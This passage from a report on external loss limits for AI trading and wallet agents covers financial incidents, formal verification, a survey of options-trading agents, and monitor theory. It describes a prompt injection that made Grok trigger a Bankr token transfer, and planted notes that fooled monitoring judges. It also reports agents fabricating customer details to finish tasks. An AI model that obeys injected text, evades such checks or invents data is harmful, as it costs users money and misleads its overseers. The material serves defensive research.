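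The test of the gate used three months of Bitcoin and Ether prices from late 2025 and a simulated account that traded perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts with no expiry date. It included attempts to break the rules, such as using too much leverage or trading in an unauthorised market. Drawdown in the table is the largest fall from a previous peak.

| Gate | Largest drawdown | Rule-breaking attempts that succeeded |
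|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 100% |
| Fixed limits on leverage, size, rate and loss | 11.8% | 88.5% |
| Limits on exposure that tighten with market conditions | 3.3% | 76.0% |
| All checks, including trust in the software's source | 3.2% | 72.8% |

The gate greatly reduced the drawdown, partly because the strategy lost money on average with or without it, so smaller positions lost less. Judging how far to trust the software made almost no difference to the drawdown. The gate enforced its limits and nothing could bypass it, but the limits didn't cover all the harm, and 72.8% of attempts still succeeded. Borjigin and colleagues attribute most of these successes to attempts near the boundary between market conditions, and to requests that were formally within the rules but still harmful in context.

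### Spending limits in smart contracts

On a blockchain, the limit can be part of the code that moves the money. A smart contract is a program that the computers in a blockchain network run and check together. Under ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens on Ethereum, an owner can let another address spend up to a set amount, called an allowance. The token's contract subtracts each transfer from the allowance and rejects any transfer larger than what remains. If the agent has an allowance of 500 tokens and transfers 300, a later attempt to transfer 250 will fail.

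This gate doesn't need price data, because it counts tokens rather than dollars. The agent can't alter it, provided that the agent has its own key and doesn't have the owner's. An agent with the owner's key could raise the allowance, or bypass it by transferring the tokens directly. If Lobstar Wilde had drawn on an allowance of $500 in a dollar-linked token from somebody else's wallet, its mistaken transfer would have cost at most $500.

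Some wallet software, such as Safe, can renew an allowance automatically after a chosen period. The total possible loss then grows with every renewal, as it does with a daily trading limit.

### Knight Capital: a limit with no connection to the orders

Knight Capital lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a program whose code its engineers could read in full. The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's order against Knight describes how the router failed.

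Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it could stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

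When the market opened, that server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the count. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

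The gate that Knight needed could have compared the shares in outgoing orders with the shares the customer had asked for and refused any excess, without any information about Power Peg. The SEC specifically mentions that Knight lacked a control that compared orders leaving the router with those entering it.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent orders. Staff watched positions on a screen that did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that had not yet filled. The router also had a price limit, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

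Before Rule 15c3-5 took effect, Knight's compliance staff had listed its controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup: hard limits and soft limits on the same order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for value. This created orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

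The software had two relevant hard limits, $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock. The trader could not override these limits, which stopped 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. Most of the other limits were soft. The software displayed 711 warnings in one window, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings together, then confirmed a final window that showed the correct total of about $196 billion.

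Missing market data made the mistake harder to notice. The software should have multiplied the number of units by the index price, about $7,684. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the sign. The order also triggered the soft limit on the whole basket, but the warning could not show the basket's value because the price was missing.

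The next system rejected seven orders because of missing data or closed markets. It sent the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day. Further controls suspended 242 of the orders while they were trading. The trader cancelled everything 14 minutes after entering the basket, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain briefly fell by just over 4%.

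The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. That is almost 70 times what the London trader wanted to sell, but it would still have stopped every order. The $2 billion limit per stock could not do this, because 349 orders just below it could add up to nearly $700 billion.

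A soft limit guarantees nothing when the trader is a language model that can dismiss the warning with a tool call, because the model might write any output, including that call. The worst case must therefore include every order that only such a limit would have stopped. A soft limit that only a separate person can dismiss is better, but its protection depends on that person reading the warnings.

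### Verifying the gate

The auditor still has to show that the gate does what its designer intended, but this is much easier than showing the same for a model. The gate for the cash account keeps two totals and a list of shares, and its rule for purchases is one inequality. The proof only had to cover a few kinds of event, such as a purchase, a sale and a cancellation. A language model has billions of weights, and there is no similar formula for prudent trading.

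Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, verify a more complicated gate in the same way. Their gate checks the commands that agents run on a computer, and it has 24 rules about files, network connections and user privileges. They wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so the rules that they prove things about are the same ones that run. For each property they define a bad state, such as one in which secret data has entered the agent's context, and prove that

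for every sequence of permitted actions, the resulting state is not bad.

Like the proof for the cash account, this proof proceeds one action at a time. Here, a bad state is a loss greater than *B*. The proof therefore covers sequences of any length, which testing cannot do. A language model writes the proofs and Lean checks them. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so nobody has to trust the language model. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their rules this way.

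The proofs start from a description of each action, such as copying one file to another. A separate program produces that description by running the command in an isolated copy of the system and observing its effects. Sistla and colleagues tested this program but did not prove it correct. Early versions missed some effects, including those of hard links, which give one file a second name. An agent told to get around the gate succeeded in 40% of attempts at first and in none after two sets of repairs. That final test had at most 150 rounds, and even 150 independent rounds without a success would be consistent with a true success rate of 2%.

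The gate stopped all 344 recorded attacks whose actions it could fully trace, and wrongly blocked 4.7% of the harmless runs. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 stopped 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave the judge the gate's rules, it raised fewer false alarms but caught slightly fewer attacks. But between a fifth and a third of the runs in the two benchmarks required judging the content of the agent's work, which no formal gate can do.

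Describing the action should be easier for a trading gate, because an order already states the stock, the side, the number of shares and the limit price, but those values can still be wrong. Suppose a developer extends the cash account's gate to accept market orders, which have no limit price, by valuing them at the latest quote. If the price feed fails and returns −1, as Citigroup's did, the gate will value a purchase of 400 shares at −$400. It will admit the order and reduce *C*, although at $50 a share the account has just spent $20,000. The agent could repeat this until the account was empty.

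A proof that the gate's own total *L* + *C* never exceeds *B* would still succeed, because the recorded total is falling. To catch the fault, the developer has to prove a bound on the actual loss. That proof requires the assumption that the account never pays more than the quoted price. Lean can show that the assumption is necessary, but someone has to make sure it holds for the price feed, or go back to accepting only limit orders.

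## Gaps in the limits around trading agents now in use

Few of the trading agents that brokers and developers have released come with a gate that caps their losses. The most detailed evidence comes from *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), which scored 26 options-trading systems by the safeguards they enforce outside the model and by the worst loss their orders could cause.

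Six searches on GitHub, a site where developers share code, returned 765 projects. A keyword filter and a reading of what remained left 215 projects in which a language model makes, proposes or can block options trades. Developers created 198 of them in 2026, and 129 in the two weeks around one online competition. The competition's lead partner was the broker Alpaca, and its rules required every entry to trade options. Of the 215 projects, 161 had no stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again.

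Scoring all 215 projects in depth was too much work, so Wang and Saxena scored the seven open-source projects they found with at least 20 stars, the eight interfaces that brokers publish for agents, and two academic systems. They added nine less popular projects for their unusual designs.

### How a $400 risk becomes a $9,900 risk

A stock option usually covers 100 shares. A put gives its holder the right to sell the shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until the option expires, and a call gives the right to buy them. The buyer pays a premium and can't lose more than that. The seller keeps the premium but has to trade if the holder demands it, so someone who sold a put with a $100 strike may have to pay $100 a share for stock worth $80.

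In Wang and Saxena's main example, an agent expects a stock not to fall. It sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95 and the same expiry date. This is a put spread, and each put is a leg. The agent receives $1 a share more for the first put than it pays for the second, or $100 in total. If the stock falls below $95, gains on the put it bought offset further losses on the put it sold, so the most it can lose is (5 − 1) × 100 = $400. Without the second leg, it could lose as much as (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900 if the stock became worthless.

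| Stock price at expiry | Result with both legs | Result without the protective leg |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The example uses a $100 premium in both cases. In practice, the agent would receive slightly more without the second leg because it would not have to pay for that leg, so the maximum loss would be slightly under $9,900.

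A limit on order size can't distinguish these two trades. Both sell one put on 100 shares, and both express the same view of the stock. A limit on order cost doesn't help either, because both orders bring money in.

Calls can be worse, because an agent that sells a call without owning the shares or an offsetting call has an uncovered position, and its possible loss is unlimited, as in a short sale. Human traders have made this mistake too. In 2018, a fund that had sold uncovered options on natural gas told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe their broker more, after the price of gas jumped 18%.

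The gate should instead limit the maximum loss, which is easy to calculate for options on one stock with the same expiry date. A graph of the loss against the stock price bends only at the strikes, so the gate just needs to calculate the loss at a price of zero and at each strike, then check whether the loss keeps growing above the highest strike. The spread loses $400 at zero and at $95, and gains $100 at $100. A gate with a $500 limit would admit the spread and refuse the single put.

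The calculation has to cover the whole account. An agent that already holds the spread could sell its $95 put, which would look like an ordinary sale of something it owns but would leave the account with the larger risk. The broker might also fill the sale of one put before the purchase of the other. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the worst loss for each leg alone as well as for the whole order. Taken literally, this would make a gate with a $500 limit refuse the spread too. It is better to send both legs as a single order, which some of the systems already do.

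### What the 26 systems enforce

Wang and Saxena looked for 18 safeguards in each system. A safeguard got the full score only if code, configuration or the platform's rules enforced it outside the model. An instruction in the prompt, an optional setting or a check that the agent could clear by itself got a partial score.

| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade with no mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model |
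|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, 20 stars or more | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, chosen for design | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Ten of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce a pre-trade limit, but this probably overstates how common such limits are. Wang and Saxena picked seven of the 22 for their designs, and six of those seven have a limit, compared with four of the other 15. Three of the ten qualify only because a person must approve every order. Only four of the 22 calculate the maximum loss and enforce a limit on it before a trade.

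The scores come from documents and public code at one point in time. A broker may run checks that it doesn't publish, and American brokers must apply some credit limits under Rule 15c3-5, so a low score doesn't prove that a ruinous order would get through. The estimates of the worst losses assume the most permissive settings and the highest level of options approval, which a particular customer may not have. One person scored the first systems, a language model helped score the 13 added later, and nobody repeated the scoring independently. Wang and Saxena did not attack any running agents, and they found no public report of a real loss by an autonomous options agent.

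### Checks that never run and checks the agent can pass by itself

A gate works only if every order passes through it. Webull's server for agents contains code that limits the value and quantity of orders, but according to Wang and Saxena, neither of the two routines that validate options orders calls it. Knight Capital's $2 million limit was disconnected in much the same way. Public, which has a server for outside agents as well as the agents in its own app, checks only the format of an order before sending it on. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX has no confirmation or preview step. On Webull, Public and OKX, a single tool call could open an uncovered position unless a later, undocumented check blocked it.

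Other systems have a check that the agent can pass on its own. At the broker tastytrade, an agent must first submit each order as a trial run. The server returns a token, which the agent must send back with the real order within 60 seconds. This confirms that the two requests match, but the same agent makes both. The open-source project OpenProphet keeps all its limits in one object that the agent can overwrite with a single call. Another, schwab-mcp, asks a person to approve each order in a chat application, but whoever runs it can remove this step with a documented setting called "jesus-take-the-wheel".

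Some checks exist only as instructions to the model. The prompt in tasty-agent requires confirmation of orders, but the code that places them executes them immediately. Lumibot, one of the most popular projects in the study, got partial scores on 17 of the 18 safeguards and a full score on none. Most of its protections were rules for the model to follow or settings that the operator could turn on. Instructions to the model, like soft limits, may prevent some honest mistakes, but they don't reduce the worst case.

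### False inputs, and true ones that mislead

None of the 26 systems authenticates the sources of the text it reads or compares market data with an independent source. Of the 22 that can place orders, 20 enforce no input controls outside the model. Anyone who can publish something an agent reads, such as a news story or a social media post, may therefore be able to influence its orders.

Text that misleads a trading agent doesn't have to be false. A put that protects against a large fall will expire worthless in most months, and an article could truthfully describe it as a drag on returns. If the agent then drops the put, a filter that looks for false statements or hidden instructions would not have flagged the article. Wang and Saxena conclude that a defence is better applied to the order than to the text.

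A gate with its own accurate data still works when the model is misled. If the model proposes to sell the single put, the gate calculates a maximum loss of $9,900 and blocks the order. The danger is much greater if the gate relies on the same false numbers as the model. *TradeTrap*, an earlier study that Wang and Saxena cite, fed a stock-trading agent false information about the state of its own account. The agent's return fell from 0.91% to -61.02%, and its use of the available funds rose from about 21% to 647%. A gate that took the account's positions from the same source would have applied its limits to the wrong totals.

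Even a gate with accurate data can allow smaller losses. Options cost more when traders expect larger price movements, and an option's implied volatility is the amount of movement its price reflects. In another of Wang and Saxena's examples, an agent buys a 30-day call at an implied volatility of 80%, just before a company announcement. If implied volatility falls to 25% after the announcement, the agent loses money unless the stock has risen by more than 8.7%. An agent with a wrong volatility figure could correctly predict a 5% rise and still lose money. Only three of the 26 systems get such figures from a pricing model or an authoritative source and check them. A maximum-loss limit would keep the loss within the premium, but it would not stop the agent from repeatedly overpaying.

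### Designs that do bound the loss

Alpaca rejects uncovered options for every customer, and Robinhood doesn't offer them to agents or anyone else. One decision by a broker can protect many badly designed agents. Of the 215 projects that Wang and Saxena found, 136 mention Alpaca in their name or description, and none of those can lose an unlimited amount through Alpaca.

The ban on uncovered options prevents unlimited losses, but the maximum loss can still be high. An account with $10,000 in cash can sell the $100 put by itself at Alpaca, because it has enough money to buy the shares if the put's holder exercises it. Its worst loss is $9,900, the same as in the example of the missing leg, so the ban doesn't prevent the jump from $400 to $9,900. The documentation for Robinhood's agent tool also covers such puts, although Robinhood's support article describes agents as only buying options.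 Wang and Saxena scored the more permissive version.

The Alpaca competition entry alpaca-options-agent was one of the two best-protected systems. Ordinary code examines each possible trade first, and the model can only decline trades that the code has approved. The code then sends both legs of a spread as one order, so neither leg can be left uncovered. Another project, agentic-trading-research, takes a simpler approach. Its code can open a position only by buying an option, within a spending cap, so the agent can never lose more than the premiums it pays.

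The two systems that enforced the most safeguards outside the model, eight each, have few users and had zero and three stars. The two most popular open-source platforms had more than 2,000 stars each, but one enforced only two safeguards and the other enforced none.

The brokers could make a larger difference. FINRA requires brokers to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading, based on the customer's experience and finances. At most brokers in the study, an agent inherits its customer's approval, though the customer's experience is no evidence about the software. Wang and Saxena propose approving the agent separately, at a level that excludes uncovered options. This would make unlimited losses impossible through six of the eight broker interfaces without changing the agents' code.

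### Lobstar Wilde and the Bankr wallets

The best-documented losses so far come from cryptocurrency wallets, where transfers are usually irreversible. In February 2026, the bot Lobstar Wilde mistakenly gave away tokens it had not bought. According to ForkLog, the bot started with SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and its developer told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the bot 5% of the supply.

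A user on X asked the bot for 4 SOL, worth about $310, for medical treatment. The bot meant to send 52,439 LOBSTAR tokens but sent about 52,439,000, a thousand times as many, according to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) reports the developer's explanation that a crash had erased the bot's conversation, including its record of the tokens it already held, so it misjudged its balance. Estimates of the tokens' value range from $250,000 to $450,000, but few people were trading them and the recipient could sell only about $40,000 worth.

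A cap of 100,000 LOBSTAR per transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the actual one, whatever the cause of the error. But the token did not exist when the developer set up the wallet, so someone would have had to add a cap for it later. A limit on SOL alone would not have stopped the transfer. When anyone can send tokens to a wallet, it is safer to block transfers of every token the owner hasn't explicitly allowed.

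Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing to an AI agent, including through public posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In early May 2026, an attacker manipulated Grok into posting a reply that Bankr's agent treated as an order to transfer three billion DRB tokens. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at roughly $150,000, while The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* puts it at about $200,000. About 80% of the money was later returned.

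An earlier version of Bankr's agent guarded against this by ignoring replies from Grok, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software. The wallet also needed a membership token to make such transfers. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker gave the wallet this token, so someone other than the owner could widen the agent's permissions.

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 wallets. It stopped all transactions and promised to repay the losses. Bitcoinist (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 each, but the total is unconfirmed. The cause is also unclear. The founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed the connection between Grok and Bankr's agent. However, one victim found no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account, which could mean that the attacker had stolen the private keys.

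Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, an undated support page, describes limits that apply outside the model. By default, a wallet can send at most $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. If these limits had applied to Grok's wallet, the attacker could have taken at most $500 in the first day. With the same limits, the 14 wallets could have lost at most $7,000 a day in total, provided the attacker went through Bankr's system. A thief with the private keys could bypass that system and send transactions straight to the blockchain, where only a limit in the wallet's own smart contract would stop them.

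The owner also needs to control who can raise the limit. Circle, which issues the dollar-linked token USDC, sets a default limit of 100 USDC a month on its wallets for agents and rejects transfers that exceed it. To change the limit, a customer must enter a one-time code that Circle sends by email. An agent that can read the customer's email could use the code to raise its own limit, and many people give their agents that access. Circle's transfer limits also cover only USDC and a similar token for euros, so they would not have capped Lobstar Wilde's gift.

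### Human approval as an outside limit

Requiring a person to approve every order is also a kind of gate. Only three of the 26 systems in Wang and Saxena's study require this approval in all their documented settings: the interfaces of Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, and a small project for the cryptocurrency exchange Deribit. Robinhood skips the approval step if the customer asks it to.

Requiring approval limits how often the agent can act, but all three of these systems can still reach an unlimited loss because the customer can approve any order that the account allows. If an agent has dropped the protective leg of a spread, the customer sees a routine order that brings in $100. The screen may not show that the maximum loss has increased from $400 to $9,900, and the customer can't see the article that led the agent to drop the leg.

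Wang and Saxena suggest three changes to make approval more useful. The request should reach the customer through a channel the agent doesn't control. It should contain a fingerprint of the exact order, so the agent can't change the order afterwards. It should also show the maximum loss, calculated by the broker. A customer who expected to risk $400 would have good reason not to approve an order that could lose $9,900. Lobstar Wilde's developer would probably have refused a request to send 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for $310.

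The Deribit project allows a person up to 30 seconds to respond to an order. At 30 seconds each, the 78 ROAR orders in the earlier example would take 39 minutes a day to review. Knight Capital's faulty router made about 1,500 trades a second. Nobody can review orders at that speed, so the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to apply their financial limits automatically, before an order reaches the market. If an agent acts unless somebody objects, the person has even less chance to intervene, because the order may fill before they have read it.

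Regulators have also seen people approve things without examining them properly. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once. In 2021, FINRA found that Robinhood had used "option account approval bots" to approve customers for options trading, with little oversight by the responsible staff. Approval probably works best when requests are rare. A broker could automatically accept small orders with a known maximum loss, ask the customer about larger ones, and refuse any order above a hard limit even if the customer approves it.

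### Who bears the loss

If the agent makes a bad trade, the customer normally pays for it. Finder's comparison of five platforms found that Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated or AI-directed decisions and makes the customer solely responsible for checking order details. Yet according to Wang and Saxena, Webull's server can place an options order without a confirmation step where the customer could check it. Public makes the customer responsible for deciding whether a strategy is suitable and for checking the agent's instructions before switching it on. Coinbase sells a separate advisory product that carries a legal duty to act in the customer's interest, but the customer must approve each action and is still responsible for the trades.

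If an American broker fails, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces missing assets up to $500,000 per customer, of which no more than $250,000 can be cash. It doesn't cover a fall in the value of an investment or a trade that the customer never intended.

In June 2026, the US House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and whether a broker still has its obligations to the customer when another company's AI places the trade. Finder had found no public reply by the time of its review.

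At least one wallet provider, MetaMask, accepts part of the risk. *Architecture*, the documentation for its agent wallet, describes a guarantee of up to $10,000 a month, subject to conditions, against losses on transactions that its security check marked as safe. Because MetaMask can lose money when the check fails, it has a direct reason to keep the check working.

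## Which rules a check on orders can enforce

The gate for the $20,000 account could calculate its limit from each order and the orders before it. Many rules that a customer or regulator might want cannot be checked from that information alone. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules a gate can enforce, and some important rules cannot be enforced by any gate.

### Safety properties

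Suppose the customer wants the agent never to hold more than 500 shares of ROAR. If the agent holds 450 and buys 100 more, that purchase breaks the rule, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. A rule against trading after the owner has revoked access works the same way. Such rules are safety properties, meaning that every violation can be identified at a definite point in a single sequence of actions.

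Suppose the customer wants the agent to eventually hedge every opening trade, which means offsetting its risk with a second trade. If the agent bought shares yesterday and has not hedged them, it may still do so tomorrow. Nobody can prove a violation from a record of the agent's orders so far, so this rule is not a safety property.

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor which watches one run of a program, and stops the program before it breaks a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can use only what the program has done so far, not what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. The monitor therefore has to judge each run by itself. It has to step in as soon as the run breaks the rule, because the run might end there, and it has to do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that can be enforced under these restrictions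 is a safety property.

The reverse is not true. If the rule is to sell everything by 4 p.m., a violation is clear at 4 p.m., but a gate can't stop the deadline from passing, and refusing orders won't sell the shares. Schneider gives the similar example of a promise that nobody will wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor also can't guarantee that a seller delivers what a customer has paid for. It can prevent the seller from doing anything else first, but the seller can stop acting altogether. Similarly, a gate could refuse all of an agent's other orders until it hedges, but the agent might never hedge.

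A gate can still enforce a stricter rule than the one the customer wants. For example, a limit of 400 shares keeps the agent below 500, but it also blocks some purchases that the customer would have allowed.

### Orders that nobody can take back

Schneider's monitor stops the whole program. A trading gate refuses one order and lets the agent continue, and it can't reverse an order that has filled. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce under these conditions. The gate must never let through a sequence of orders that breaks the rule, and it must never block or change anything in a sequence that complies. Ray's theorem is that a gate can do both if and only if

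- the rule is a safety property, and
- the gate can work out, from its record and the proposed order, whether that order would break the rule.

If both conditions hold, the gate can refuse exactly the orders that would break the rule, as the gate for the cash account did.

The rule has to be a safety property. If it weren't, some endless sequence of orders would break it even though the agent could still have complied after any order in the sequence. The gate would have to allow each order, because an agent that later complied could have sent the same orders up to that point. It would therefore let the whole sequence through and fail to enforce the rule.

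Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The hedging rule is the trading equivalent. Suppose the agent wants to buy 100 shares of ROAR and could hedge them with a put. The gate has to allow or refuse the purchase before it can determine whether the agent will buy the put, so it may allow a purchase that the agent never hedges or block one that the agent would have hedged a minute later.

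Software that can hold an action back can avoid this problem by keeping the payment until the confirmation arrives. A trading gate could hold the purchase until the agent proposes the put, but by then the price may have moved. A more practical rule is to accept the purchase only if the put is part of the same order. This rule is a safety property, but it also blocks purchases by agents that would have hedged later. Ray proves that letting the gate replace orders doesn't add to the rules it can enforce. The gate that Borjigin and colleagues designed, which shrinks risky orders, therefore can't enforce more rules than one that refuses them, though it may be less disruptive.

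Someone who writes a long list of rules might also want a program to check whether the list could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every list if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can test whether a counter is zero. The proof uses the halting problem, as does the proof of Rice's theorem. For a large class of rules whose counters only go up, such as caps on total spending, a program can always find the answer, although it may take a long time. Positions go down when the agent sells, so complicated rules about several positions may fall outside this class, but a simple cap of 500 shares is still easy to check by hand.

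### Why the gate needs a memory

A cap of $5,000 per order doesn't limit the total, because an agent can spend $20,000 in five orders of $4,000. In a 2016 online discussion of trading software, someone proposed a one-line filter on trade size, and another participant objected that an AI would split the trade in two. An agent might also split an order without trying to evade the cap, because traders often split large orders to get a better price.

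A running total like the one in the cash account's gate solves this, but it has to cover everything the customer wants to limit. If the gate caps spending at $5,000 a day but keeps a separate total for each stock, the agent can still spend $4,000 on each of five stocks. Ray's example is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, which needs one counter per recipient per day and a clock that the agent can't change.

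*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a running total could limit what an agent shared from a user's calendar. The user had agreed to a limited amount of sharing. With no guard, the open model Qwen3-30B exceeded that amount in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was permissible by itself. A guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose made almost no difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures eliminated the violations and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the results are better evidence about the guards than about how often agents in general exceed such limits.

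A check's memory is only useful if it contains the events that the rules depend on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, the test with malicious instructions hidden in text. Each rule required an approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as a payment. But the recordings contained no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment.

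| Recorded runs | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking tasks | 97.4% | 79.2% |

Rules that used more of the history, such as where the agent had got a payee's details, were better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary work. But an attacker could defeat a simple version of this check by planting one line of text, which worked on 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by tying the details to the particular lookup that produced them. A trading gate should likewise take its record of fills from the broker and ignore what the agent has written about them.

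### Rules that need judgement

A customer might tell the agent to trade only on reliable news. The agent would break this rule with a particular order, so in principle the rule is a safety property. But nobody can write a formula for reliable news, so the gate has to rely on a judge, a fallible classifier that is often another language model. Ray's theorem assumes that the judge's answers are correct, but a real judge misses some violations and blocks some good orders.

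Suppose an agent or a broker's many agents send 10,000 orders, 10 of them abusive. The judge misses 10% of the abusive orders and wrongly blocks 2% of the others.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 abusive orders | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 good orders | about 200 | about 9,790 |

Only about 4% of the orders the judge blocks are abusive, even though the judge sounds accurate. A person who spent 30 seconds on each blocked order would need an hour and three-quarters to review them all, and would find nine abusive orders. Even with a false-block rate of 0.2%, the judge would refuse about 20 good orders to stop nine abusive ones.

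A judge usually scores each order, and the gate blocks orders that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more good orders. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to this tradeoff. For any given information about the order, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and no combination of judges using the same information can do better.

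A check that misses few attacks can block many legitimate tasks. Ray had 23 judges score 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. With a threshold chosen to keep misses below 10%, the open model Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. At that rate, it would refuse about 7,800 of the 9,990 good orders in the example. But the judges were given only a short instruction, with no information about what the agent had read or done.

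More information can help a lot if the judge can use it. In another of Ray's tests, each of 123 pairs contained the same tool call twice, requested once by the user and once by untrusted text that the agent had read. A judge that sees only the call would be right half the time, because the two calls are identical. When also shown where the request came from, a judge with 7 billion weights rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion weights did so in only 56.1%.

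Mistakes also accumulate over a day. If the judge misses each abusive order with a probability of 10%, independently, an agent that sends ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Ray's simplest method of keeping the daily risk below 5% divides that 5% by the number of decisions in a day. For an agent that makes 78, the judge may then miss no more than about 0.064% of violations. Setting a threshold that strict requires at least 1,559 recorded violations, and with fewer the method blocks everything. In Ray's test, all 23 judges blocked everything even at a 5% target for a single decision, because that target requires at least 19 recorded violations and Ray set each threshold on only half of the 35 attacks.

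The method also assumes that future violations will resemble the recorded ones, but an attacker can deliberately make them different. Ray added a short note to the attacks stating that an administrator had already approved them. The note raised the miss rate of eight of the 11 judges tested by 20 to 60 percentage points. A trading agent that has read a malicious web page could attach a similar note to its orders.

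### What the agent does after a refusal

Testing a judge on recorded orders doesn't show how well it will work as part of a gate, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that behave identically when there is no gate. Each proposes an action that may be a violation, and if the gate allows it, the next action is harmless. If the gate blocks the first action, one agent then behaves well, but the other may try a new violation. Tests without a gate can't distinguish the two agents, so they can't predict how often a gate would have to intervene.

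Ray also ran a small open model on 949 tasks with and without a gate. The stricter of two gates reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Across 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and five succeeded only with it. For the more lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it.

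Agents may also fail to find a permitted way to finish the job. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on customer service for an airline and a shop, with another copy of the same model checking each action. The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks within the rules. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative. Many violations involved made-up customer details. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it.

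The rate of safe completions was below 3% even without the checker, so the checker did not cause the low rate. Larger models may recover from a refusal more easily. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), rates the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single study.

If the gate can check a rule exactly, such as a limit on a running total, the rule holds whatever the agent sends after a refusal. If a judge checks the rule instead, each refusal gives the agent another chance to get a bad order through. It therefore makes sense to test the agent with the gate switched on and to pause the agent after a few refusals.

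### Rules about what the agent would otherwise have done

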